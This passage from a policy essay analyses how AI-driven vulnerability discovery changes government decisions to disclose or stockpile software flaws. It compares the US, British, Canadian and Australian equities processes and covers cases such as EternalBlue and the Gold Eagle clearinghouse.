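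The table also shows how the risk grows the longer an agency keeps a flaw. At 20% a year, an agency that uses the mail-server flaw for six months and then reports it runs about an 11% risk that somebody else finds it first. If it keeps the flaw for five years, the risk is 67%. At the fastest rate, the risk is about 50% after only six months, and the VEP's yearly review would come after most of the flaws had been found.

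The risk of discovery changes as a flaw ages. The flaws RAND studied became public faster in their first year and a half than later, presumably because the easy ones were found first. An old flaw may therefore be more likely to stay secret than a new one, at least until the tools improve. Discoveries are also correlated. A researcher who works out a new way to attack mail servers may find three of the agency's flaws in a week.

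### Who finds the flaw

If a defender rediscovers the flaw, the agency loses its access, but the public mostly benefits because the discovery leads to a patch. If an attacker finds the flaw, nobody reports it and the danger grows.

Neither study measures how often attackers make these discoveries. Ablon's slides divide the people looking for flaws into a friendly private group, its adversaries, and the public, which includes software makers and bug hunters. The decision to keep a flaw should depend on how much the friendly group's discoveries overlap with its adversaries'. The more they overlap, the stronger the case for disclosure. RAND could measure only the friendly group's overlap with the public.

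Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the same objection and suggests that the substitute could overestimate the risk. The substitute could also underestimate the risk, because a foreign agency that finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so its discovery might never enter the data.

In the model, the total rate is the sum of a defenders' rate and an attackers' rate. If attackers find flaws at a rate of 0.05 a year and nobody else is looking, they have a 22% chance of finding the mail-server flaw within five years. If defenders with AI tools also search, at the fastest rate in the table, the chance that attackers find it first drops to about 3.5%, because a defender usually finds it sooner. But if attackers also become ten times faster, that chance rises to about 27%. Faster discovery can therefore make the public safer or less safe, depending on who speeds up more.

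So far there is little sign that attackers have gained the most from AI bug-finding. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI help, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, according to The Next Web. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that in the first half of 2026 such flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited than others. But these figures cover only flaws that someone, usually a defender, publicly attributed to AI. An attacker who finds a zero-day with a model doesn't credit the model, so the figures can't rule out a rise in secret rediscovery.

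### What AI does to the rate

The clearest sign that AI has raised the rate comes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet and every Android phone. Willy Tarreau, a maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said the kernel's security team used to receive two or three reports a week. By early 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. Every day, two people also reported the same flaw, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

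Tarreau did not say how many reports were duplicates. But if a typical day brings five to ten reports, and two of them describe the same flaw, the reports cover four to nine different flaws, and roughly 11 to 25% of those flaws have two finders. That is similar to the rates from 2017, but the second report now arrives within days.

In May the maintainers wrote this experience into their rules, in a paragraph that Tarreau drafted and another maintainer, greg k-h (2026), approved. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that anyone who finds a bug with AI help "must treat it as public", on the grounds that several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Under the rules, reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug, which maintainers can ask for privately.

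Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports*. He blamed duplicate bug reports on different people finding the same bugs with the same tools, as GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reports.

This is good evidence about flaws reported to Linux, but it doesn't measure rediscovery in general. The maintainers were overwhelmed and had a practical reason to move reports off a private list, where reporters couldn't see what others had submitted. Many reporters probably gave similar models similar instructions, so they would tend to find the same easy flaws. An agency with expert staff could search differently and keep only what others had missed.

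Greg Dahlman raised a version of this objection on oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, shortly before the Linux text appeared. Another member, Jeremy Stanley, had considered assuming that anybody could easily find a flaw that an AI had found, and no longer keeping such flaws secret. Dahlman replied that the difficulty depends on how the AI found the flaw (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). If somebody found it by running a small free model on a desktop computer, plenty of other people could do the same. A flaw that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing might be much harder to find again.

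Results from two of Anthropic's models support this. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post by Aggarwal and Singh of the bug-reporting company HackerOne, describes a test on about a thousand open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 caused around 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos caused 595, so somebody with only Opus would have missed more than half of the crashes Mythos found. Mythos also took full control of ten programs, which Opus never did.

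The counts don't show how many crashes the two models had in common, so the overlap could be much smaller. A better test would run models from different companies on the same code, with the same budget, and compare the lists of confirmed flaws. An agency with early access could run this test on its own stockpile. If a model that anyone can download finds the mail-server flaw in a day, the agency should not treat that flaw as a secret.

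Dahlman's argument holds only temporarily, however. A flaw that only the best model can find stays hard to find only while that model is ahead, and Anthropic expected Mythos to stay ahead for six to twelve months. An agency that found the mail-server flaw with an unreleased model would have to assume that others will be much more likely to find it once that model, or one like it, is released.

The evidence from Linux may also not apply to closed-source products. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) says it is an open question how well AI works on commercial software without its source code, but expects models will soon be able to find flaws from the shipped program alone. Software makers can already search their own source code. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 169 flaws in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026).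 Not all of these flaws were in Microsoft's own products; only 208 of June's were. Still, Microsoft is now much more likely each month to fix a Windows flaw that an agency is keeping secret.

### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

The rediscovery rate depends on how many flaws there are. If flaws are sparse, say six serious ones in a product, two skilled teams are quite likely to find the same one, and fixing one makes a real difference. If they are dense, say 6,000, two teams could work for years without finding the same flaw, and fixing any one would barely help.

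*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a 2005 paper by Eric Rescorla, questioned whether searching for flaws was worth the effort. Rescorla took something like the dense view, arguing that software has so many bugs that rediscovery is very unlikely. Ozment (2005) responded with Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws. That share is higher than one would expect if flaws were practically endless and people searched at random.

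The security researcher Dan Geer suggested estimating the number of flaws in software with a method biologists use to count frogs. For example, they might catch 41 frogs, mark them and let them go. If they later catch 62 and six have marks, the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or 424 frogs. In software, the flaws a first team finds are like the marked frogs, and a small overlap with a second team's findings means that many flaws remain.

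Another version of the method removes each flaw once it is found. If two searches of equal effort find n₁ and then n₂ flaws, the original number was about n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂). If one team finds 80 flaws and a second team then finds 60, the estimated total is 320. Aggarwal and Singh imagine an AI system that finds 800 and then 720, which would give an estimate of 8,000. They conclude that flaws were always dense and that older methods were too slow to show it.

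Their AI figures in that calculation are hypothetical, but they also give a real example. In two weeks, Opus 4.6 searched about 6,000 files of Firefox, which experts had been checking for decades, and filed 112 reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious. This shows that a well-tested product can still have plenty of undiscovered flaws, but not how many. HackerOne also sells services for dealing with such flaws.

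The frog method also assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch, but some flaws are easier to find than others. Two people using the same model may find nearly the same flaws even if thousands of others exist, and their overlap would then make the estimated total too low. This may well explain how Linux can have both a flood of new flaws and daily duplicates.

To keep a particular flaw secret, an agency therefore needs to search where other people aren't looking, even when the software has many flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that until recently there were too few skilled people to examine more than a small part of any large program, so attackers and defenders usually looked in different places. AI lets both examine much more of it. The essay predicts that this will eventually favour defence, after a bad couple of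 years in which patches arrive too slowly.

An earlier simulation by Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel of MIT also found that rediscovery depends on the software. Herr and colleagues report that it estimated a rate of 9% for immature programs and under 1% for mature ones. In Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, Moussouris says that defenders gain more from finding the same flaws that attackers have stockpiled than from fixing thousands of others.

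### "Nobody but us"

The NSA calls a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", if it believes only the United States can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that would still take "four acres of Cray computers" to use. He argued that the NSA has no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw fixed.

How long a flaw stays exclusive depends heavily on why the agency thinks nobody else can use it. A flaw that requires a secret key stays exclusive for as long as the key is safe, however good AI becomes. If a flaw requires access to a particular undersea cable, a better model won't help a country that can't reach the cable. But if the NSA's only advantage is that its experts are better at finding and exploiting flaws, AI directly weakens that advantage. The mail-server flaw is in this last group, since a model found it and wrote the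 exploit overnight.

If flaws are dense and rivals search elsewhere, an agency can make a decent case that a flaw is NOBUS even without special equipment. The case is much weaker if flaws are sparse or if everyone's tools find the same ones. The agency should therefore have to reassess each NOBUS judgement by a set date, probably months rather than years away with today's tools.

The NSA may have considered the flaws its tools exploited NOBUS ("nobody but us") because nobody else knew about them. After the tools leaked, other attackers could exploit the same flaws, and some of the tools were easy enough for unskilled attackers to use.

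### What a rival would do

The decision also depends on what other countries do with the flaws they find. In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010), Moore, Friedman and Procaccia model this as a game between two states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it or have it patched for everyone, but doesn't know whether the other state has already found it.

If only one state holds a flaw, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. Each state also loses δ, between 0 and 1, from any unpatched flaw, for the harm that criminals and others could do with it. Patching the flaw gives both states a payoff of 0.

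If one state always patches, the other does better to stockpile, because the worst that can happen is that its rival also finds the flaw and has it patched. It is therefore unstable for both states to always patch unless δ is 1, its maximum. If the social cost is low and the states are about equally skilled, both stockpile. If the social cost is higher, one patches and the other keeps stockpiling.

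Moore and colleagues then vary r, the chance that the second state rediscovers the flaw. Their payoffs imply that two evenly matched states will both stockpile as long as the social cost, δ, is below (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r). With r at 5.7%, that limit is 0.89, a social cost nearly as bad as having a rival hold the flaw alone. The limit falls to 0.67 at 20% and 0.14 at 75%. These values of r are the one-year rates from the table. Those rates cover rediscovery by anybody, so they overstate the chance that the rival finds the flaw.

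In a second game, the states can attack. If both hold the same flaw, whichever uses it first wins. Evenly matched states both attack, and again it's never stable for both to patch. A higher chance of rediscovery still makes patching more attractive, since the rival might attack first with the same flaw.

The games assume that there are only two states, patches are instant, attacks always work, and nobody can use a flaw for a while and then report it. The payoffs are assumptions too. But the effect of rediscovery doesn't depend much on these details, and it suggests a problem with early access. While one agency has a model that its rivals lack, r is low for the flaws it finds, and the temptation to stockpile is strongest. When the rivals get a similar model, the agency has more reason to disclose, but by then the rivals may have found the flaws too.

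### EternalBlue

Rediscovery usually costs an agency one flaw at a time. A thief can take the whole collection, along with working exploits.

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It let an attacker take over a computer remotely without its owner clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence. They had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

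In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The NSA reportedly then warned Microsoft about the flaw used by one of the tools, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, began infecting computers on May 12. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later put the cost of the disruption at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses range from $4 billion to $8 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

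NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread from there to companies around the world, destroying data. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

The NSA's retention of the flaw was only one cause of this damage. A patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. NotPetya also spread by using stolen passwords, which worked even on patched machines. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, organisations would have had years instead of weeks to install the patch. Far fewer computers would still have been vulnerable in 2017, and the exploit the Shadow Brokers published would have been much less useful.

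Hayden had defended the agency after Edward Snowden's leaks, but after this leak he said he could not defend an agency that had powerful tools and couldn't protect them.

A target can also capture an exploit when an agency uses it. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt them from traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. The agency can't prevent this by guarding its own servers, and the risk grows each time it uses the exploit.

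### Theft from contractors

The government also relies on companies to keep exploits secret. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million.

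Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received a sentence of more than seven years in February 2026. The theft had gone on for about three years. During that time, an official reviewing one of the stolen flaws might have correctly concluded that rediscovery was unlikely, even though Russia already had the flaw.

In March 2026 Google described Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits. Google first saw a surveillance company's customer using parts of it, then people it suspected were Russian spies using it against Ukrainians, and finally criminals in China using it. TechCrunch reported, citing former employees, that Trenchant had built at least some of it. Google couldn't tell how the exploits had spread, but suspected there was a market for second-hand exploits.

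These cases don't give a yearly rate of theft that could go into the model, because agencies don't publish how many exploits they hold and some thefts probably never come to light. But even a small risk of theft is serious when it applies to every flaw at once. If an agency had a 2% chance each year of losing all 50 of its flaws, it would lose an average of one a year to theft, compared with three to rediscovery at RAND's rate. But a theft would give an attacker all 50 together, possibly before any of the makers had started on a patch.

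## How allied governments make the same decision

Britain, Canada and Australia have each published an account of how they choose between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. All three belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States and New Zealand, and each has one agency that handles both foreign espionage and cyber defence, as the NSA does. The biggest difference from the American process is that these three governments mostly leave the choice to the agency that found the flaw, whereas the US board includes departments like Commerce and the Treasury. The agency's choices then depend largely on how it divides power between its spies and its defenders, and on who reviews its decisions afterwards.

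### Britain

GCHQ published its Equities Process in November 2018 and acknowledged that it doesn't disclose every flaw it finds. If one of its analysts found a flaw in mail server software used by both a foreign ministry and hospitals, for example, GCHQ would have to decide whether to disclose it.

The finding goes to the Equities Technical Panel, a group of specialists from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. That description comes from the 2018 report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog for the agencies' surveillance and hacking powers.

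The next stage is the Equity Board. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive. Other departments send representatives "as required", so the health department might get a say about the hospitals, but it has no permanent seat. The chief executive also chairs the Equities Oversight Committee, which checks that the process is working and considers cases the board refers to it.

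SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* describes the head of the NCSC as the final arbiter and identifies this as the main difference from the American system, where the NSA runs the secretariat. In exceptional cases the NCSC's head can refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary, but the published wording leaves that choice to the NCSC's head. In the United States, any agency with a stake can appeal if it loses. On paper, Britain gives its defenders a stronger position than the United States does. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and its head works for GCHQ's director, whose spies may want to use the flaw.

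GCHQ discloses flaws by default and may keep one secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" benefit to national security, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* lists three things GCHQ weighs: ways to reduce the danger, the flaw's intelligence value, and the risk to Britain and its allies of keeping it secret. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said GCHQ might also keep a flaw secret because disclosure could make the product's users less safe. GCHQ reviews its decisions within 12 months, or sooner if it learns something new.

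SecurityWeek reports that Britain and the United States each exempt from the process any flaws the other has shared. GCHQ also leaves out flaws in products that their makers no longer support, reasoning that nobody would write a patch.

That reasoning can be wrong. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let a stranger take complete control of some older Windows computers over a network. Microsoft considered it serious enough to patch even Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported.

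BlueKeep is also one of the few public cases that show something of how the British process works. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, gave three possible explanations. GCHQ might have found the flaw and reported it, used it until an adversary captured the exploit, or caught an adversary using it. Weaver thought all three would be to GCHQ's credit, but in the second case GCHQ would have left a hospital with old computers, for example, exposed for as long as the flaw was useful. Weaver asked GCHQ to disclose which explanation was true, because an adversary would learn nothing new from the answer.

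### Checks on the British process

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that Britain's decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence community. It wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations, but Britain has relied on inspection instead.

Inspectors have been more active than SecurityWeek expected. It doubted that inspection would amount to much, because the law forbids the commissioner to jeopardise an intelligence operation. The inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 to examine the process and also watched an Equity Board meeting. IPCO found that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it was assessing their combined risk over time. The same question is worth asking of any agency. If an agency retains 50 flaws, any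 one of them may well stay secret for a year, but at least one will almost certainly become known in that time. A board that considers one flaw at a time could make 50 reasonable decisions without noticing the combined risk.

In January 2022, more than three years after the process was published, the inspectors concluded that it was working effectively and that GCHQ was recording its reasons in enough detail. They were less sure how much it covered. GCHQ runs the process for the whole government, and in IPCO's *Annual Report 2022* the inspectors asked how it ensured that the panel considered flaws other public bodies had found or acquired.

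At first IPCO inspected the process only because GCHQ's director had invited it to. Since December 8, 2022, regulations covering audit, inspection and investigation have required it to do so (Home Office, 2022).

The watchdog can also demand documents. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to show it some papers behind authorisations for intelligence work overseas, the first refusal by any public authority. The commissioner formally requested them under the power to compel disclosure, and the next Foreign Secretary handed them over in September. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), which describes the dispute, also warns that further budget cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. It lists the Equities Process among the duties IPCO has taken on without extra money.

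According to the same report, neither GCHQ nor MI5, the domestic security service, could find a considerable number of its memory sticks, laptops and other removable media when the inspectors asked about them. Some of the missing items might have held top-secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. The audit concerned surveillance data, and there is no indication that any exploits went missing. Still, an agency that loses track of its memory sticks can't be fully confident that nobody will steal an exploit.

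Britain doesn't require GCHQ to publish how many security flaws it discloses or keeps secret. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspected GCHQ's decisions in 2019 and 2022 and found them well reasoned, but its accounts of those inspections don't include the numbers either, so outsiders don't know what GCHQ usually decided.

### Canada

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's counterpart to the NSA, has published its rules as *CSE's Equities Management Framework*. A technical panel assesses each flaw and makes a recommendation. Its members come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (CSE's defensive side) and from the agency's signals intelligence and research branches.

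The recommendation goes to an Equities Review Board with two chairs, one from the Cyber Centre and one from signals intelligence. The board decides by consensus. If it can't agree, the heads of the two sides try to reach a decision. If they can't agree either, the case goes to the chief of CSE, who is in charge of both sides.

The board also has members from two agencies outside CSE, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). These members are hardly neutral, since both agencies investigate people and may want to use flaws to do so. Nobody on the board represents hospitals, software makers or the public.

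Most of the questions about risk concern Canadian systems. CSE considers whether the government or critical infrastructure relies on the product, whether it is widely used in Canada, and which adversaries could use the flaw against Canadian networks. A mail server that few Canadians used would score low even if half the hospitals in Europe ran it. CSE can also reduce the risk of keeping a flaw secret by developing a protection for government and critical infrastructure systems. A protection for the mail server might cover federal departments and some hospitals but leave a small business open to attack.

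CSE also considers whether the maker is able and willing to fix the flaw. It can postpone a disclosure if releasing the information would raise the risk to Canadians, and resume it once the risk has fallen. This could matter more now that reports from AI tools are overwhelming volunteer maintainers. CSE might reasonably judge that a project with 200 reported flaws still unpatched couldn't cope with another. The framework requires CSE to review decisions to retain a flaw at least every 12 months, but sets no explicit time limit on postponed disclosures, even though the maker doesn't know about the flaw in either case.

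The framework bases the decision "exclusively" on what best protects the security of Canada and Canadians, and contains no presumption of disclosure. But an older document, the *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*, says that the process favours disclosure unless there is a very good reason against it, and that any decision to retain a flaw must have a time limit. It also notes that McAfee and Microsoft publicly credited CSE with reporting flaws in 2018.

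The Canadian rules are broader than the American ones in one respect. They cover flaws that CSE has discovered "or otherwise obtained", with no published exception for purchases or sensitive operations.

Canada's intelligence watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), told CSE in September 2023 that it was starting a review of the framework. The review was to examine how CSE weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure, according to NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Equities Management Framework* (2025). In July 2025 NSIRA listed the review as "Submitted" and posted the letter announcing it, but not the findings. Those findings could be the best available evidence of how a dual-mission agency applies such rules.

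### Australia

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gathers foreign intelligence, hacks in support of the military and runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre. It first posted its policy, *Responsible release principles*, in March 2019, with so little publicity that hardly anyone outside the technology world noticed, according to The Strategist's *Balancing secrecy and openness*. SecurityWeek describes the document as one page of text and two diagrams.

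The technology news site ARN quotes the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) as writing, "Our starting position is simple: when we find a weakness, we disclose it." ASD makes an exception for a flaw that presents "a novel opportunity to obtain foreign intelligence that will help protect Australians", which it says might be better kept secret in the national interest.

ASD's "novel opportunity" test is looser than the American and British tests, which require an overriding case for secrecy, because almost any good zero-day could count as a novel opportunity. ASD may be just as strict in practice, but outsiders have less to hold it to. The wording matters more now that ASD has joined Project Glasswing and can find flaws much faster.

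### The four processes compared

| | United States | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the panel | Ten departments and agencies | Intelligence and defence specialists, then a board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC | CSE's spies, defenders and researchers, then a board that adds the police and CSIS | ASD decides; its membership rules are unclear |
| Do civilian departments vote? | Yes | Only when the board brings them in | No, apart from the police | No sign that they do |
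| Default | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose, according to the fact sheet | Disclose |
| Review of retained flaws | Every year | Within 12 months | At least every 12 months | Unclear |
| What the government publishes | The charter, and one year's total of disclosures | The process, and some inspection findings | The framework, but not the watchdog's review | A short statement of principles |

The default is nearly the same in all four countries, so the second and last rows are more useful for comparing them. The United States is the only one that gives a regular vote to departments with no spies or police of their own. Britain is the only one where inspectors from outside the agency, in this case GCHQ, have reviewed past decisions and published their findings, so no country has both safeguards.

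### Countries that separate the missions

Germany, France and the Netherlands each have a civilian cybersecurity agency outside their foreign intelligence service, but the separation is incomplete.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, answers to the Interior Ministry, while the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, answers to the Chancellery. But the Interior Ministry is also responsible for the federal police, the domestic intelligence agency and ZITiS, an office set up in 2017 to develop surveillance and hacking tools for them. The minister responsible for the BSI therefore also has an interest in some flaws staying unpatched.

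Germans have argued for years about a national procedure for this decision. In June 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a complaint about a state law that let police hack suspects' devices. It dismissed the complaint on procedural grounds, but held that the state has a duty to protect people from flaws the authorities know about. Each time an authority wants to keep a flaw open, it must work out how likely others are to learn of it, weigh that against the benefit of using it, and tell the maker unless the benefit is greater. On this reasoning, the case for secrecy weakens if AI makes rediscovery more likely.

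Later that year the parties forming a new government went further, promising that the state would neither buy flaws nor keep them open, and that a more independent BSI would lead efforts to close them. Their coalition collapsed in November 2024 without passing such a law. Germany thus has a constitutional duty to weigh each case, but no published procedure like the American one to show how its agencies do so.

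In France, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI answers to the prime minister, while the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, belongs to the armed forces ministry. A 2018 government review of cyber defence presented this separation as a strength of the French model, but also called for closer coordination between the defenders, spies and military. French law encourages people to report flaws to ANSSI. When someone does so in good faith, the agency doesn't have to refer them to prosecutors and must keep their identity confidential. People may trust this offer more when it comes from an agency that doesn't hack. France doesn't appear to have published rules on when the DGSE may keep secret the flaws it finds.

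The Dutch arrangement is more mixed. The Netherlands has a civilian National Cyber Security Centre, but its general intelligence service, the AIVD, both hacks foreign targets and advises the government on protecting sensitive information. The police follow a stricter rule than any of the four published processes imposes. If they use an unknown flaw, they must report it to the maker, and a prosecutor can delay the report only with a judge's authorisation. The rule doesn't apply to the intelligence services. In 2019, Kees Verhoeven, a member of parliament, proposed a common procedure for the whole government, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

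### Whether a separate agency solves the problem

Separation works well for flaws that the civilian agency finds or receives. If the BSI ran Mythos on the mail server, its staff would have no operation to protect, so reporting the flaw to the maker would be the obvious choice. Researchers who distrust spies might also be more willing to share their findings with a civilian agency.

Making the defensive agency independent does nothing about flaws that the spies find. The BND could discover the same mail-server flaw and keep it without the BSI ever hearing about it. Levy made this point in a blog post, quoted by ITPro, defending Britain's arrangement. If the NCSC were independent, he argued, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to them. Levy was defending his employer, and nobody has published figures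 that would test the claim. But his reasoning seems right, unless the law gives the separate agency a seat on a board that reviews the spies' discoveries. In the United States, CISA's parent department has a vote on such a board.

Another objection is that a civilian agency may lack the skill to find serious flaws. This used to be a strong argument for keeping defence close to the intelligence agencies, which could recruit and train rare experts. AI weakens it, because Anthropic engineers with no security training used Mythos to produce a working exploit overnight. The civilian agency would still need people to confirm the findings and work with the software's makers, but these are defensive skills, and an agency that already handles vulnerability reports should have some of them.

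The more serious problem is that a separate agency may have to share its findings anyway. German law allows the BSI to support the police and intelligence services in certain cases, and a ministry could also ask for the findings. Whether separation protects the hospitals therefore depends mainly on whether the civilian agency can refuse to hand over an unpatched flaw, or can at least report it to the maker first.

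### When one ally shares a flaw with another

Intelligence agencies normally share information on condition that the recipient won't pass it on without the originator's consent. When the information is about a flaw, the originator can effectively veto disclosure, because telling the maker would mean passing it on.

According to SecurityWeek, Britain and the United States exempt flaws they receive from each other from review, although the public text of the American charter is less definite. Canada's CSE still assesses a flaw that came from an ally, and treats the ally's similar review as just one factor. The Cyber Centre can therefore argue for disclosure, though CSE may already have promised not to disclose the flaw.

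Suppose the NSA finds the mail-server flaw with Mythos, the American board votes to keep it, and the NSA shares it with GCHQ. The American criteria contain no specific question about harm to allies, so the board may not have considered the risk to British hospitals. The flaw is exempt from GCHQ's own process, which would have considered the risk to Britain. Both governments could therefore follow their rules without either one considering the hospitals. The American charter allows the NSA to warn the NCSC through classified channels, but the NCSC could then give the hospitals only vague advice.

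Exemptions like these also give two agencies an opportunity to evade review at home, by each searching the software that the other cares about and swapping the results. There is no public evidence that any agencies have done this. The finder's own government should still review the flaw, but it would be judging a product that its own citizens might hardly use.

AI complicates the question of who the originator is. None of the published processes has a separate rule for flaws found with AI, and it isn't clear whether any of these six governments explained in 2025 or 2026 how it would treat them. The July 2026 advice to software makers, which British and Dutch bodies co-published, didn't cover flaws that a government keeps. IPCO's 2024 report describes a new framework for deciding which uses of AI fall within its remit. The framework concerns investigatory powers, such as interception, and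 searching a mail server's source code may not involve any of them. IPCO could presumably still examine what GCHQ did with a flaw found this way.

If the NSA sends GCHQ a confirmed flaw, the NSA is clearly the originator. If it sends a list of 30,000 unconfirmed items and a British analyst spends two days proving that one of them is real, both agencies have a claim to be the originator. The American board might not have considered that item, so GCHQ couldn't fairly treat it as already assessed by an ally. Under the Canadian wording, CSE would have to assess such an item from scratch.

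Allies may also find the same flaw separately. If GCHQ runs the same model on the same mail server, it may well find the flaw that the NSA is using, and its duty to consider disclosure should apply in full. The NSA would lose its access if GCHQ told the server's maker, so it would have a strong reason to ask GCHQ not to. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that British staff discuss flaws with their NSA colleagues. After such a discussion, GCHQ might struggle to show that it had found the flaw independently. A dated log of the model's run, made before any contact with the NSA, would show that it had, and an inspector could check the log.

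## Sending unpatched flaws to a government clearinghouse

An agency that both defends and hacks systems can also learn of a flaw from someone who wants it fixed. In July 2026 the United States launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them on for repair. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, supports Gold Eagle. A hospital that reports an unpatched flaw might also give the NSA a new way into foreign systems, and the public rules only partly prevent this.

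### Who runs Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from scanning the same software twice, to find and confirm flaws, and to coordinate repairs. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The order sets no limit on what any of them may do with the flaw reports.

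The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. This may be partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA contributes its existing programme for coordinated disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform, and the institute's CERT/CC works with the software makers.

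The Pentagon's role is less clear. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) credits the department with working with the Treasury, CISA and industry on faster detection and response, but doesn't mention the NSA. The law firm Steptoe lists the NSA's director among the clearinghouse's members, though the order requires only consultation. NSA staff may be checking reports and reading the whole database, or they may have done nothing since the planning stage. At launch, the administration hadn't specified who would run daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

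### From report to patch

Suppose a security firm working for a hospital finds the mail-server flaw with an AI model and reports it to the government.

Published accounts from two law firms disagree about where a report goes first. Steptoe describes people submitting flaws to VINCE, CERT/CC's Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which refers them to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) instead describes Gold Eagle collecting AI-generated reports and sending selected ones to VINCE. CISA's August guidance fits the second account. According to the summary in Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle sorts reports first, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. Ordinary reports should still go straight to VINCE, which has been running since 2020.

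Gold Eagle's software then validates the report by checking whether it describes a real flaw and whether somebody else has already sent it in. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory also handle cases for CISA. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026), by their team leader, describes analysts searching public CVE records and old cases before they open a new one.

The clearinghouse then has to rank the flaw. CISA and CERT/CC already share a ranking method that produces a recommended action instead of a score. In CISA's version, the analyst asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. The administration hasn't explained whether Gold Eagle ranks flaws this way. Any sensible ranking would put the mail-server flaw near the top for the same reasons an offensive team would want it, so a ranked list of unpatched flaws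 is more useful to an attacker than an unsorted one.

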